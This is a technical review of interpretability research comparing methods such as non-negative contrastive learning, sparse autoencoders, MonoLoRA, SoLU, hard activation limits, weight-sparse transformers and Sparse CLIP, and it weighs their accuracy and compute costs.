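Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar for different pictures. Let f(x) be the list for picture x, x⁺ another copy of the same picture, and x_1 to x_M other pictures. The loss is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σ exp(f(x)·f(x_i)) ) ]

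Rotating all the lists leaves their dot products unchanged, so this loss doesn't favour any particular axes. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) changes that by applying a ReLU to the outputs. The lowest possible dot product is then zero, which two pictures have only when no unit is active on both. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose dot product is also zero, but NCL doesn't allow the negative value. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, under simplifying assumptions and with as many units as classes, giving each class its own unit minimises the loss.

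The other method trains an SAE on the network's outputs without changing the network. The SAE has 2,048 features, the same as the number of outputs, and keeps only the 256 largest activations for each picture.

Zhang and colleagues measured monosemanticity by taking the pictures that activate a unit and calculating the share that belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this "semantic consistency" averaged 1.0% for ordinary units, 12.3% with NCL and 7.2% with the SAE. Even with NCL, most of the pictures that activate a typical unit come from outside its main class. Ordinary units would also score exactly 1.0% if every picture counted as activating them, which may be what happened, since units without a ReLU are almost never exactly zero.

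### Wrong labels and damaged pictures

Zhang and colleagues used these methods to train ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-100 and on CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes. They then froze the networks, replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' outputs. Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label for a class is still 11 times as common as any particular wrong one, so a classifier can still learn the classes. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

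| Data and features | All labels correct | 30% wrong | 60% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8% | 60.1% | 54.9% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100, NCL | 66.7% | 63.9% | 60.6% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.2% | 60.5% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.5% | 52.1% | 49.5% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, NCL | 52.8% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.4% | 52.9% | 50.5% | 39.1% |

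These figures come from the first version of the paper. Repeated runs for the final version gave similar results, with margins of error of at most 0.4 points. The gains are much smaller when few labels are wrong. On ImageNet-100 with 2% wrong labels, NCL raised accuracy by 0.8 points and the SAE by 0.5. With 10% wrong labels, both raised it by about 2 points. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, NCL lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points.

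The researchers also trained classifiers on correct labels and tested them on altered pictures from ImageNet-100. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, accuracy was 28.9% with ordinary features, 33.3% with NCL and 30.7% with the SAE. On sketches, pictures with altered textures, and the standard corruptions, NCL raised accuracy by about 2 points and the SAE by less than 1. Neither method improved accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures, so better clean accuracy can't explain these gains.

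### Fine-tuning with few examples

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on labelled pictures, with or without a ReLU between the network and the classifier. With only 10% of the ImageNet-100 training pictures, the ReLU raised test accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9%, a gain of 3.7 points (the paper's text gives 3.9). The gain shrank to 2 points with 20% of the pictures and to half a point with all of them.

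The ReLU lowered accuracy on the training pictures from 88.5% to 83.6% in the 10% case, so it seems to reduce overfitting. It also raised test accuracy from 32.7% to 46.2% when 80% of the labels were wrong.

### Is monosemanticity the cause?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to better separation between features, but their methods change several things at once. NCL makes the outputs non-negative, sparser and more specific to one class. One could test the effect of non-negativity by applying a ReLU to the outputs of an ordinarily trained network before training the classifier, but the paper doesn't include this control. Width is unlikely to explain the gains, because the classifier receives 2,048 numbers with all three kinds of features.

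Sparsity is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of features the SAE keeps for each picture:

| Features kept | All labels correct | 60% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 58.3% | 45.9% |
| 256 | 66.1% | 58.6% | 45.7% |
| 1,024 | 66.8% | 55.2% | 38.9% |
| No SAE | 66.8% | 54.9% | 34.5% |

Sparser features generally gave higher accuracy when the labels were wrong, but the sparsest features gave lower accuracy when the labels were correct. We would expect this if sparsity discards detail that a classifier could use to memorise wrong labels. The features might also become more monosemantic as they become sparser, but the paper doesn't report semantic consistency for each setting. Sparsity and monosemanticity are hard to separate in any case. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, 2025) found that sparsity and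 a large number of features most influenced how monosemantic an SAE's features were. A better control would be an equally sparse code whose features have no clear meaning.

Another control involves the projector, two extra layers that contrastive learning adds on top of the network and that researchers often remove after training. NCL applies its ReLU after the projector. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the classifier on features from before the projector, with 90% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 9.8% with NCL and 9.7% with ordinary training. So the benefit appears only in the layer that NCL makes more monosemantic.

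However, the projector raised the accuracy of *ordinary* features from 9.7% to 34.4%, even though their semantic consistency afterwards was only 1.0%. This 24.7-point gain is larger than the further 13.7 points from NCL, so something other than monosemanticity must matter a great deal. When the labels were correct, using features from after the projector instead of before it lowered NCL's accuracy from 69.5% to 66.7%.

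Semantic consistency, like class selectivity, is an indirect measure of interpretability. It uses the same 100 classes that the classifier must learn, and a unit that responds mainly to one class helps the classifier recognise that class easily. A unit that responds to stripes might be just as easy to understand but help less when labels are unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. The test scripts in their published code cover wrong labels, random noise and small training sets. A network can tolerate random noise and still be easy to attack, as the earlier interference example showed.

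### Keeping only the most active units

An older experiment found similar benefits from sparsity without trying to make units monosemantic. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers learn sparse activations under ordinary training. About half the ReLU units in each layer are active before training, but in the trained language model T5-Base, on average only about 3% were active on any one input. Larger models were even sparser. The training data don't fully explain this sparsity, since fewer than 10% of units were active in each layer of an image classifier trained on entirely random labels.

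Li and colleagues then enforced sparsity with the same rule as the k-winners-take-all defence, but tested it on noise rather than attacks. The table compares two ImageNet classifiers, an ordinary vision transformer with 3,072 of these units in each layer and a version that keeps 128 of them.

| Test | Ordinary | 128 units kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% wrong labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
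| Accuracy after training with 80% wrong labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy under Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

When 80% of the labels were wrong, the ordinary network's test accuracy started to fall after about 45,000 training steps, while its training accuracy kept rising. The sparse network's test accuracy improved until the end of training. Stopping the ordinary network's training earlier would therefore have removed part of the difference between the two networks.

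Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the remaining units were easier to interpret, so sparsity may have helped partly by making those units more monosemantic. Still, the experiment shows that a simple limit on activity can produce the same pattern of results. It also gives some independent support for the gains with wrong labels, which is useful because nobody appears to have published a replication or refutation of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

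### MonoLoRA

Zhang and colleagues also tried their idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 language model trained to avoid harmful answers. Fine-tuning such a model can weaken this training, even when the new data is harmless. They started from LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that freezes a layer's weights W_0 and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The first version of the paper gives the formulas for a layer's output y, where x is its input:

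LoRA: y = W_0 x + A B x

MonoLoRA: y = W_0 x + ReLU(A ReLU(B ReLU(x)))

The model was fine-tuned either to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or to follow general instructions (Dolly). Two other models, ShieldGemma and Beavertails, then scored its answers for harmful content. Lower safety scores are better.

| Fine-tuning data and measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
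| SST2, ShieldGemma score | 4.83 | 7.90 | 3.53 |
| SST2, Beavertails score | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| SST2, task accuracy | 88.65% | 92.78% | 94.84% |
| Dolly, ShieldGemma score | 4.83 | 6.12 | 6.04 |
| Dolly, Beavertails score | 20.9 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| Dolly, task score | 10.21 | 14.08 | 14.48 |

The only large safety difference is in the ShieldGemma score after training on SST2. By that score, the model was safer after fine-tuning with MonoLoRA than before. Preserving the original safety training wouldn't explain that improvement. The paper gives no margins of error for the other, smaller safety differences. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, LoRA and MonoLoRA had the same average score.

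The evidence that MonoLoRA's units are monosemantic is also weak. Zhang and colleagues used the share of zero activations as a proxy, and found 37% to 46% with MonoLoRA and none with LoRA. But a ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero if they are random and centred on zero, so these figures don't show that training made the units specialise. The outer ReLU also prevents fine-tuning from lowering a layer's outputs. This might limit how much the model changes, whatever its units represent.

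MonoLoRA also has the practical drawback that its extra ReLUs make it impossible to merge its matrices into the original weights after training. Developers can do this with standard LoRA, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

### Should training encourage or inhibit monosemantic units?

Researchers have also reported gains in language models both from encouraging monosemantic units and from inhibiting them. *Learning from Emergence* argues for inhibiting them, partly because of an experiment with units that respond to French. Switching off such a unit raised the loss on French text less in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. But this might be because larger models have more units that can perform the same function.

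The method scores a unit by how far its current output z is from its average output z̄, relative to its variance S²:

score = (z − z̄)² / S²

During training, the method replaces the output of the highest-scoring unit with its average, so that later layers have to rely on other units. Because blocking a unit would otherwise make it more active, the method also reverses the sign of the unit's gradient. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on average but 7 for pictures of cats. Later layers receive 1, and the training update would raise this to 2. With the sign reversed, the unit's real output falls from 7 to 6 instead of rising to 8.

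The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 with tuned settings. Three sizes of an image classifier called Swin improved by at most 0.3 points. Two simpler methods raised the middle-sized Swin's accuracy from 83.2% to 83.4%, as much as the untuned main method did, even though they slightly increased monosemanticity by the same measure. The benefit may come from occasionally removing important units, as dropout does, rather than from reducing monosemanticity.

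Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argue the opposite. They first checked whether larger models really are less monosemantic, using a unit's bias multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. In a simplified model where n features that never occur together share two dimensions, this product is

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

It is 0 for four features and −1 for six, so a lower value suggests that more features share the space. Yan and colleagues found no clear relationship between monosemanticity and model size. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model seemed more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model seemed less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two larger GPT-2 models they compared seemed more monosemantic than a smaller one.

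This product isn't a reliable measure either. It would have ranked the units in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks the wrong way round, because the monosemantic ones had negative biases.

Yan and colleagues then studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. They measured decorrelation, meaning how different a layer's activations are for different inputs, and found that DPO increased it in Llama 2. They took this as a sign that monosemanticity is useful and added a penalty to encourage it:

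penalty = ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

Each row of Z is the layer's activation vector for one input, scaled to length 1, so the entries of ZZᵀ are the similarities between inputs. The penalty is zero when every pair of different inputs has a similarity of zero. Yan and colleagues report that adding this penalty to DPO made activations sparser and widened the gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers.

The two sides use measures that can disagree, so they haven't shown opposite effects of the same property. Suppose 1% of inputs contain a dog, another 1% contain a wheel, and a layer has one unit for each that outputs 1 when active. *Learning from Emergence* would give each active unit a score of 99. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both dogs and wheels, which lowers the scores to about 50. But dog and wheel inputs still have a similarity of zero, so the decorrelation measure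 doesn't change.

Each measure is also wrong about some units. A unit that responds to French on 0.5% of inputs and to chess on another 0.5% also scores 99, because the score depends on how rarely the unit is active, not how many meanings it has. If two French sentences activate only a "French" unit, their similarity is 1, so the decorrelation penalty discourages that unit even though it is monosemantic.

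The revised method in *Learning Towards Emergence* replaces the reversed gradient with a loss term that pulls activations towards their average. It still targets unusual activations, so it doesn't resolve the dispute. SAEs could provide a more direct test, but Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) caution in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* that SAEs also separate features incompletely and are not reliably monosemantic.

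## What sparse weights and interpretable architectures cost in accuracy and compute

Researchers have also tried to get interpretable units by redesigning a network and training it from scratch. Reported effects range from no measurable loss of accuracy to a 1,000-fold increase in compute. The methods that lose little accuracy and need little extra compute constrain only part of the network or still allow superposition, so they don't show that a fully interpretable network could do the same.

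### Softmax linear units

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Most units of interest are in the MLP layers. Each unit passes its input through an activation function, often GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1.

In GeLU, that number depends only on the unit's own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made it depend on every unit in the layer, so that units compete. Their function, SoLU, gives unit i the output

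SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

With SoLU, four units with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 have outputs of about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02, so the strong units suppress the weak ones. SoLU also shrinks features less when they have their own unit. The input (2, 0, 0, 0), concentrated on one unit, keeps 71% of its length, while (1, −1, 1, −1), which has the same length but is spread over four units, keeps only 31%.

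SoLU alone made units much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. One would expect such a drop if networks need shared units. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization step after SoLU, which almost eliminated the drop. They trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, at sizes up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Most differences in loss were within 0.01 nats, or about a 1% change in the probability of the correct next word or word fragment. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

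On seven benchmarks, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. The TriviaQA result is consistent with a loss of superposition, which would be expected to do the most harm to rare features such as obscure facts, but a difference on one test is weak evidence.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit, reading about 20 passages in which it was strongly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance with so few units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in the largest model may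 represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

### How normalization can hide superposition

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so the result always has the same length. In the example above, SoLU reduces the spread-out input to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and layer normalization turns this back into the original input, (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread over many units can therefore have small activations where the researchers inspected it and still reach the next layer at full strength.

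Elhage and colleagues suspect that at least part of the recovered performance came from superposition still carried in small activations. If so, SoLU gives some features their own units but makes the others harder to find. They still consider SoLU a net gain because people can understand more of the units.

If they are right, the loss without normalization is a better measure of how much reducing superposition this way hurts performance. It probably overestimates the harm, though, since normalization may also have helped by keeping activations on a suitable scale.

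The interpretability scores have a related weakness because the evaluators looked only at strong activations. SoLU works by shrinking weak activations, which may carry a unit's other meanings. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure, particularly for designs that encourage strong activations to be monosemantic.

### Hard limits on active units

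Setting the weaker units to exactly zero prevents this, since normalization can't restore a zero to its old value. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models this way on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 MLP units each, and only the eight most active units in each layer stay on at each position in the text.

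GPT-4o-mini described 100 units from each model, based on the texts that activated each unit most. It then used each description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate the unit. Half of those 20 texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Units per layer | Limit on active units | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ordinary model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
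| Ordinary model with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width accounts for only a small part of the improvement, because the ordinary model of the same width scored much lower. But the sparse model needed eight times as many units as an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

The sparse layer needs somewhat less computation than that. An ordinary MLP layer does half its multiplications to calculate its units' activations and half to compute its output from them. The sparse layer has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the top eight, but uses only those eight to compute its output. With ideal software, it would do about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer that reaches the same loss.

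Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula for the loss, where M is the number of units per layer divided by 256, and K is the number allowed to be active:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, cutting the active units from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the rise. They see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models. But they fitted the formula only to five-layer models trained on children's stories, which need far fewer rare features than a general language model. At the widest and sparsest setting, 23% of the units were almost never active, so some of the extra width was going unused.

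To test what happens when a layer loses its extra width, they also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. It did so fairly accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, and each of its units combined about 150 of the sparse ones. One unit responded to words for parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This supports the view that polysemantic units are a compressed version of a wider, more interpretable layer.

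*Training for Interpretability*, an essay on a similar experiment, compares a hard limit with three penalties added to the training loss. The models had six layers and about 30 million parameters, and were also trained on TinyStories. The essay measures polysemanticity by how evenly a unit's activity is spread over different kinds of context. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

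| Method | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8 | None |
| Only the top 10% of units active | 20.5 | −30% |
| Penalty on units active in many contexts | About 20.3 | −20% |
| Penalty on total activation (L1) | About 22.8 | −5% |
| Penalty on correlation between units | About 21.3 | +15% |

The last result is unsurprising, because uncorrelated units need not be monosemantic. In the earlier rotation example, both units respond to dogs and wheels, yet their activations can be uncorrelated.

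These figures deserve less weight than those of Korznikov and colleagues. About 35% of the units in the best model never became active. The perplexities are also high compared with that of Korznikov and colleagues' main model, whose loss on the same collection of stories corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3. The two experiments may tokenize text differently, but the essay's models may also have been trained too little to show what a well-trained model would lose.

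### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues mainly restricted connections rather than activity. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, usually over the first half of training, until as few as one weight in a thousand remained. A weight at zero still received updates, so it could return if an update made it large enough.

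A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels or collect many unrelated features. The residual stream of a typical model in these experiments has 2,048 channels, and an ordinary unit would read from all of them. Gao and colleagues had to protect each unit's last four connections to reduce the number of units that stopped working altogether.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by how small a part of the model could do a simple task:

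1. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.
2. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and channels that keeps the loss at 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%. They froze everything else at its average activation.
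3. They counted the connections in the remaining circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on general Python code. The models also seemed to rely on these circuits, because removing one and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One MLP unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections, so most of them are used for something else.

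### The frontier between capability and interpretability

With the total number of weights fixed, including zeros, making a larger share of them zero shrank the circuits but raised the loss, so the developer has to trade capability against interpretability. Gao and colleagues improved this tradeoff by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. In a wider model, the same number of connections can go in more possible places, and each unit has fewer connections.

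A developer can reduce this loss of capability by making the model wider, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model, although they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They also began to test whether sparse models can help explain ordinary ones.

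Circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. A small circuit can contain polysemantic units, and Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Sparser models did worse on a different measure, as their circuits generally lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced each activation with one of two values, "on" or "off". Some of these models' units therefore seem to carry information in how strongly they activate, which makes them harder to explain fully.

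### What individual weights do

Circuits for hand-picked tasks might make a model look easier to understand than it is. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead samples nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tests whether a short rule can describe when each one matters.

They removed one weight at a time and found the positions in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass.

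The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed. To pass the strict test, a rule had to work reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | One new sample of text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 5.0% | 0.4% |

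Drori's two story models, trained in 2026, provide the best comparison because they have the same architecture. In the strict test, the share of weights that were interpretable was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The Python model and Pythia are harder to compare because they were trained on very different texts, and code may be easier to describe with short rules.

Even in the Python model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. A weight can fail because it does several things or because what it does is hard to express as a short rule about the nearby text. Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models.

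Drori's sparse model combines sparse internal layers with an ordinary dense output layer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this recovers some of the capability lost when every layer is sparse. They measured interpretability rather than capability loss, so their results don't show how much capability the model loses for each additional interpretable weight.

### Sparse CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a model can be made interpretable without losing performance. CLIP learns to match pictures with text through contrastive learning, with one network producing a list of numbers for each picture and another for each caption. *Sparse CLIP* applies a ReLU to these lists, as non-negative contrastive learning does, and lengthens them from 768 numbers to 55,296.

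The ReLU and the longer lists were both necessary. In small trial runs, the ReLU lowered accuracy when the lists stayed short, and longer lists helped only with the ReLU. An L1 penalty and a hard limit on how many numbers could be active both did worse than the ReLU, perhaps because they forced the lists to be sparse from the start of training.

Qin and colleagues then trained two sparse versions of ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, on 2.2 billion captioned pictures and compared them with a dense version. The sparse versions differ in how many numbers are active for a typical input. The table shows accuracy without training on the specific tests.

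| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six object-recognition tests, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six tests with finer categories | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Naming marked objects in a picture | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the right picture for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

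The sparse versions were consistently worse at matching pictures with captions, the task CLIP is trained on. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the sparse lists mostly describe a picture's main subject, while the test captions often mention several things. This looks like the loss of minor features that superposition theory predicts, but it might also come from a training setting they changed to control sparsity.

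The longer lists also give the sparse versions 14% more parameters in the picture network. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters might account for some of the gains. A dense model with the same number of parameters would be a fairer baseline.

Qin and colleagues measured interpretability by how similar the pictures that activate each feature are to each other, as judged by OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet pictures, their sparser version scored 0.559. Two of other researchers' SAEs, trained on existing CLIP models, scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the whole collection of pictures scored 0.485. This suggests that training for sparse features can work better than extracting them afterwards, but the SAEs came from different CLIP models. Qin and colleagues also didn't score their own dense version, so the result doesn't measure how much interpretability their changes added.

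The changes in *Sparse CLIP* affect only the model's final output. The many layers that produce it are still ordinary ones, with whatever polysemantic units they would normally have. The paper shows that a large model can have a more interpretable output with little loss of accuracy, but not that all its units could be made interpretable with so little loss.

### Experts and other interpretable designs

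In mixture-of-experts language models, a router chooses which blocks, or experts, to use, but the units inside an ordinary expert are usually still polysemantic. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to change this. MoE-X uses ReLUs inside the experts to make their units less active. MONET and MxD create hundreds of thousands of very small experts from a compact set of weights, so that each can specialise in something narrow. But with so many experts, the router can easily overuse some and underuse others.

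Other designs in the survey change what the model is allowed to represent:

- **Backpack language models** give each word several fixed vectors, roughly one for each sense, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect and edit a single sense, but adding fixed senses may not capture meanings that depend on how words interact.
- **Codebook features** replace a layer's state with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. The tests used fairly small models and few tasks.
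- **CoCoMix** trains a model to predict SAE features as well as the next word, then mixes those predictions into its later processing. The result depends on how good the SAE features are.
- **Concept bottleneck models** first predict a set of concepts that people chose and base the answer only on those, which often lowers accuracy because the set leaves out useful information. Newer versions recover accuracy by adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts.

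The side channel has the same problem as layer normalization in SoLU models. Performance improves because information can bypass the interpretable part of the network, so part of the computation can no longer be inspected.

The survey concludes that interpretability and performance "need not be mutually exclusive", but it doesn't compare interpretable models with ordinary ones of the same size and compute budget. It also notes that most of the interpretable models have been tested only at small or moderate scale. They show that interpretable designs can work, but not how those designs would affect a large model's accuracy and compute requirements.

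Another option is sparse attention, which developers can add after ordinary training. An attention head normally draws a little information from almost every earlier position in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model so that each head used only a few positions. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and researchers needed fewer intermediate components to trace how one feature influences another.

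The small drop in performance is partly by design. The method builds on earlier work by Lei and colleagues that removes attention links only while the loss stays at the level of an ordinary model, so the number of links it can remove varies. It makes the routes between positions easier to follow but does not make any MLP unit monosemantic.

### Why the costs differ so much

Part of the difference comes from hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices in blocks and are much slower at anything else. According to Gao and colleagues, the block-multiplying circuits on Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

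Weight-sparse models can't use this speed well because their nonzero weights are scattered. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns has about 16,800 nonzero weights if one weight in a thousand is nonzero. If the chip divides the matrix into 512 blocks of 128 by 256, each block contains about 33 of them on average, and almost certainly none is empty. The chip therefore has to process every block, although more than 99.8% of the numbers in each are zeros and all the nonzero weights would fill only about half of one block if packed together.

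Forcing the zeros into a regular pattern helps only a little. Nvidia's chips can skip two out of every four weights, which at best doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues found that when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, the normally slower circuits are faster because they don't need the weights grouped into blocks. They argue that even a chip built for sparse models could never be as efficient as one built for dense models, because each weight needs its own route through the chip.

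Training requires additional compute and memory. To decide which weights should be nonzero, the method calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The model also starts out dense. Better software could reduce some of this overhead, but the optimisation methods that Gao and colleagues used prevented them from using it during training.

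Mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem because each expert's weights form a dense block, and the chip can skip whole experts. These models can therefore be many times wider without a matching increase in compute. A limit on active units falls between these cases. The chip can do the multiplications in blocks, but it has to calculate every unit's activation before selecting which ones to keep. Korznikov and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models as evidence that the extra width is computationally practical, but their own design doesn't get that saving because it has no router to predict which units will matter.

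SoLU and the ReLU in *Sparse CLIP* barely change the amount of computation, mainly because they constrain the network less. Longer vectors still take up more memory, and 55,296 numbers was the most that Qin and colleagues could fit on their processors.

The 100- to 1,000-fold compute overhead of weight sparsity thus comes from both arithmetic wasted on zeros and capability lost because the model has fewer connections. Better hardware or software could reduce only the wasted arithmetic.

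### Were these models more robust?

Hardly any studies have tested how these methods affect robustness. The experiments with SoLU, hard limits on active units and weight-sparse transformers measured how well the models predicted and how interpretable they were, but not their accuracy under a standard adversarial attack or on systematically corrupted inputs. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of one circuit to write code that made the model miscount brackets, so interpretable circuits can still be easy to fool. *Training for Interpretability* lists adversarial robustness as a test that was planned but not carried out.

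*Sparse CLIP* has the most relevant results because five of its six object-recognition tests use unusual pictures instead of standard ImageNet pictures. These pictures are difficult but not altered to attack the model.

| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that other classifiers get wrong) | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 75.9% | 77.2% | 76.8% |
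| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet-v2 (a newly collected test set) | 71.5% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 67.1% | 66.5% | 66.1% |

The 0.5-point improvement in the six-test average comes entirely from ImageNet-A. On the other five tests, the dense model averages 76.6% and the less sparse of the two new versions averages 76.4%. Sparse features therefore seem to help with some kinds of unusual images and slightly hurt with others.

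Korznikov and colleagues have published all 35 of their models, including a sparse one and an ordinary one with the same loss. Attacking both would take fairly little compute and would test whether more interpretable units make a language model more robust to attack, without a difference in general capability confounding the result.

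## Whether the interpretability gained is real and worth its price

The methods that made models easier to interpret required between almost no extra compute and 1,000 times as much. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on what a developer could learn from an ordinary model with less compute, and on whether a better interpretability score means people understand the model better.

### Compute or accuracy?

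One way to compare methods is to define the tax as a ratio at equal loss:

tax = compute the interpretable model needs / compute an ordinary model needs

A tax of 1 means that interpretability is free. Comparing two models of the same size can make the price look much smaller. Suppose loss falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−0.05), so that doubling the compute lowers it by about 3.4%. An ordinary model has a loss of 2.00, and an interpretable model of the same size, trained with the same compute, has a loss of 2.10. At fixed size, the penalty is 5%. But to bring the interpretable model down to 2.00, the developer has to multiply its compute by

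1.05^(1/0.05) = 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

The 100- to 1,000-fold overhead of weight-sparse transformers would correspond to a loss 26% to 41% higher at equal compute.

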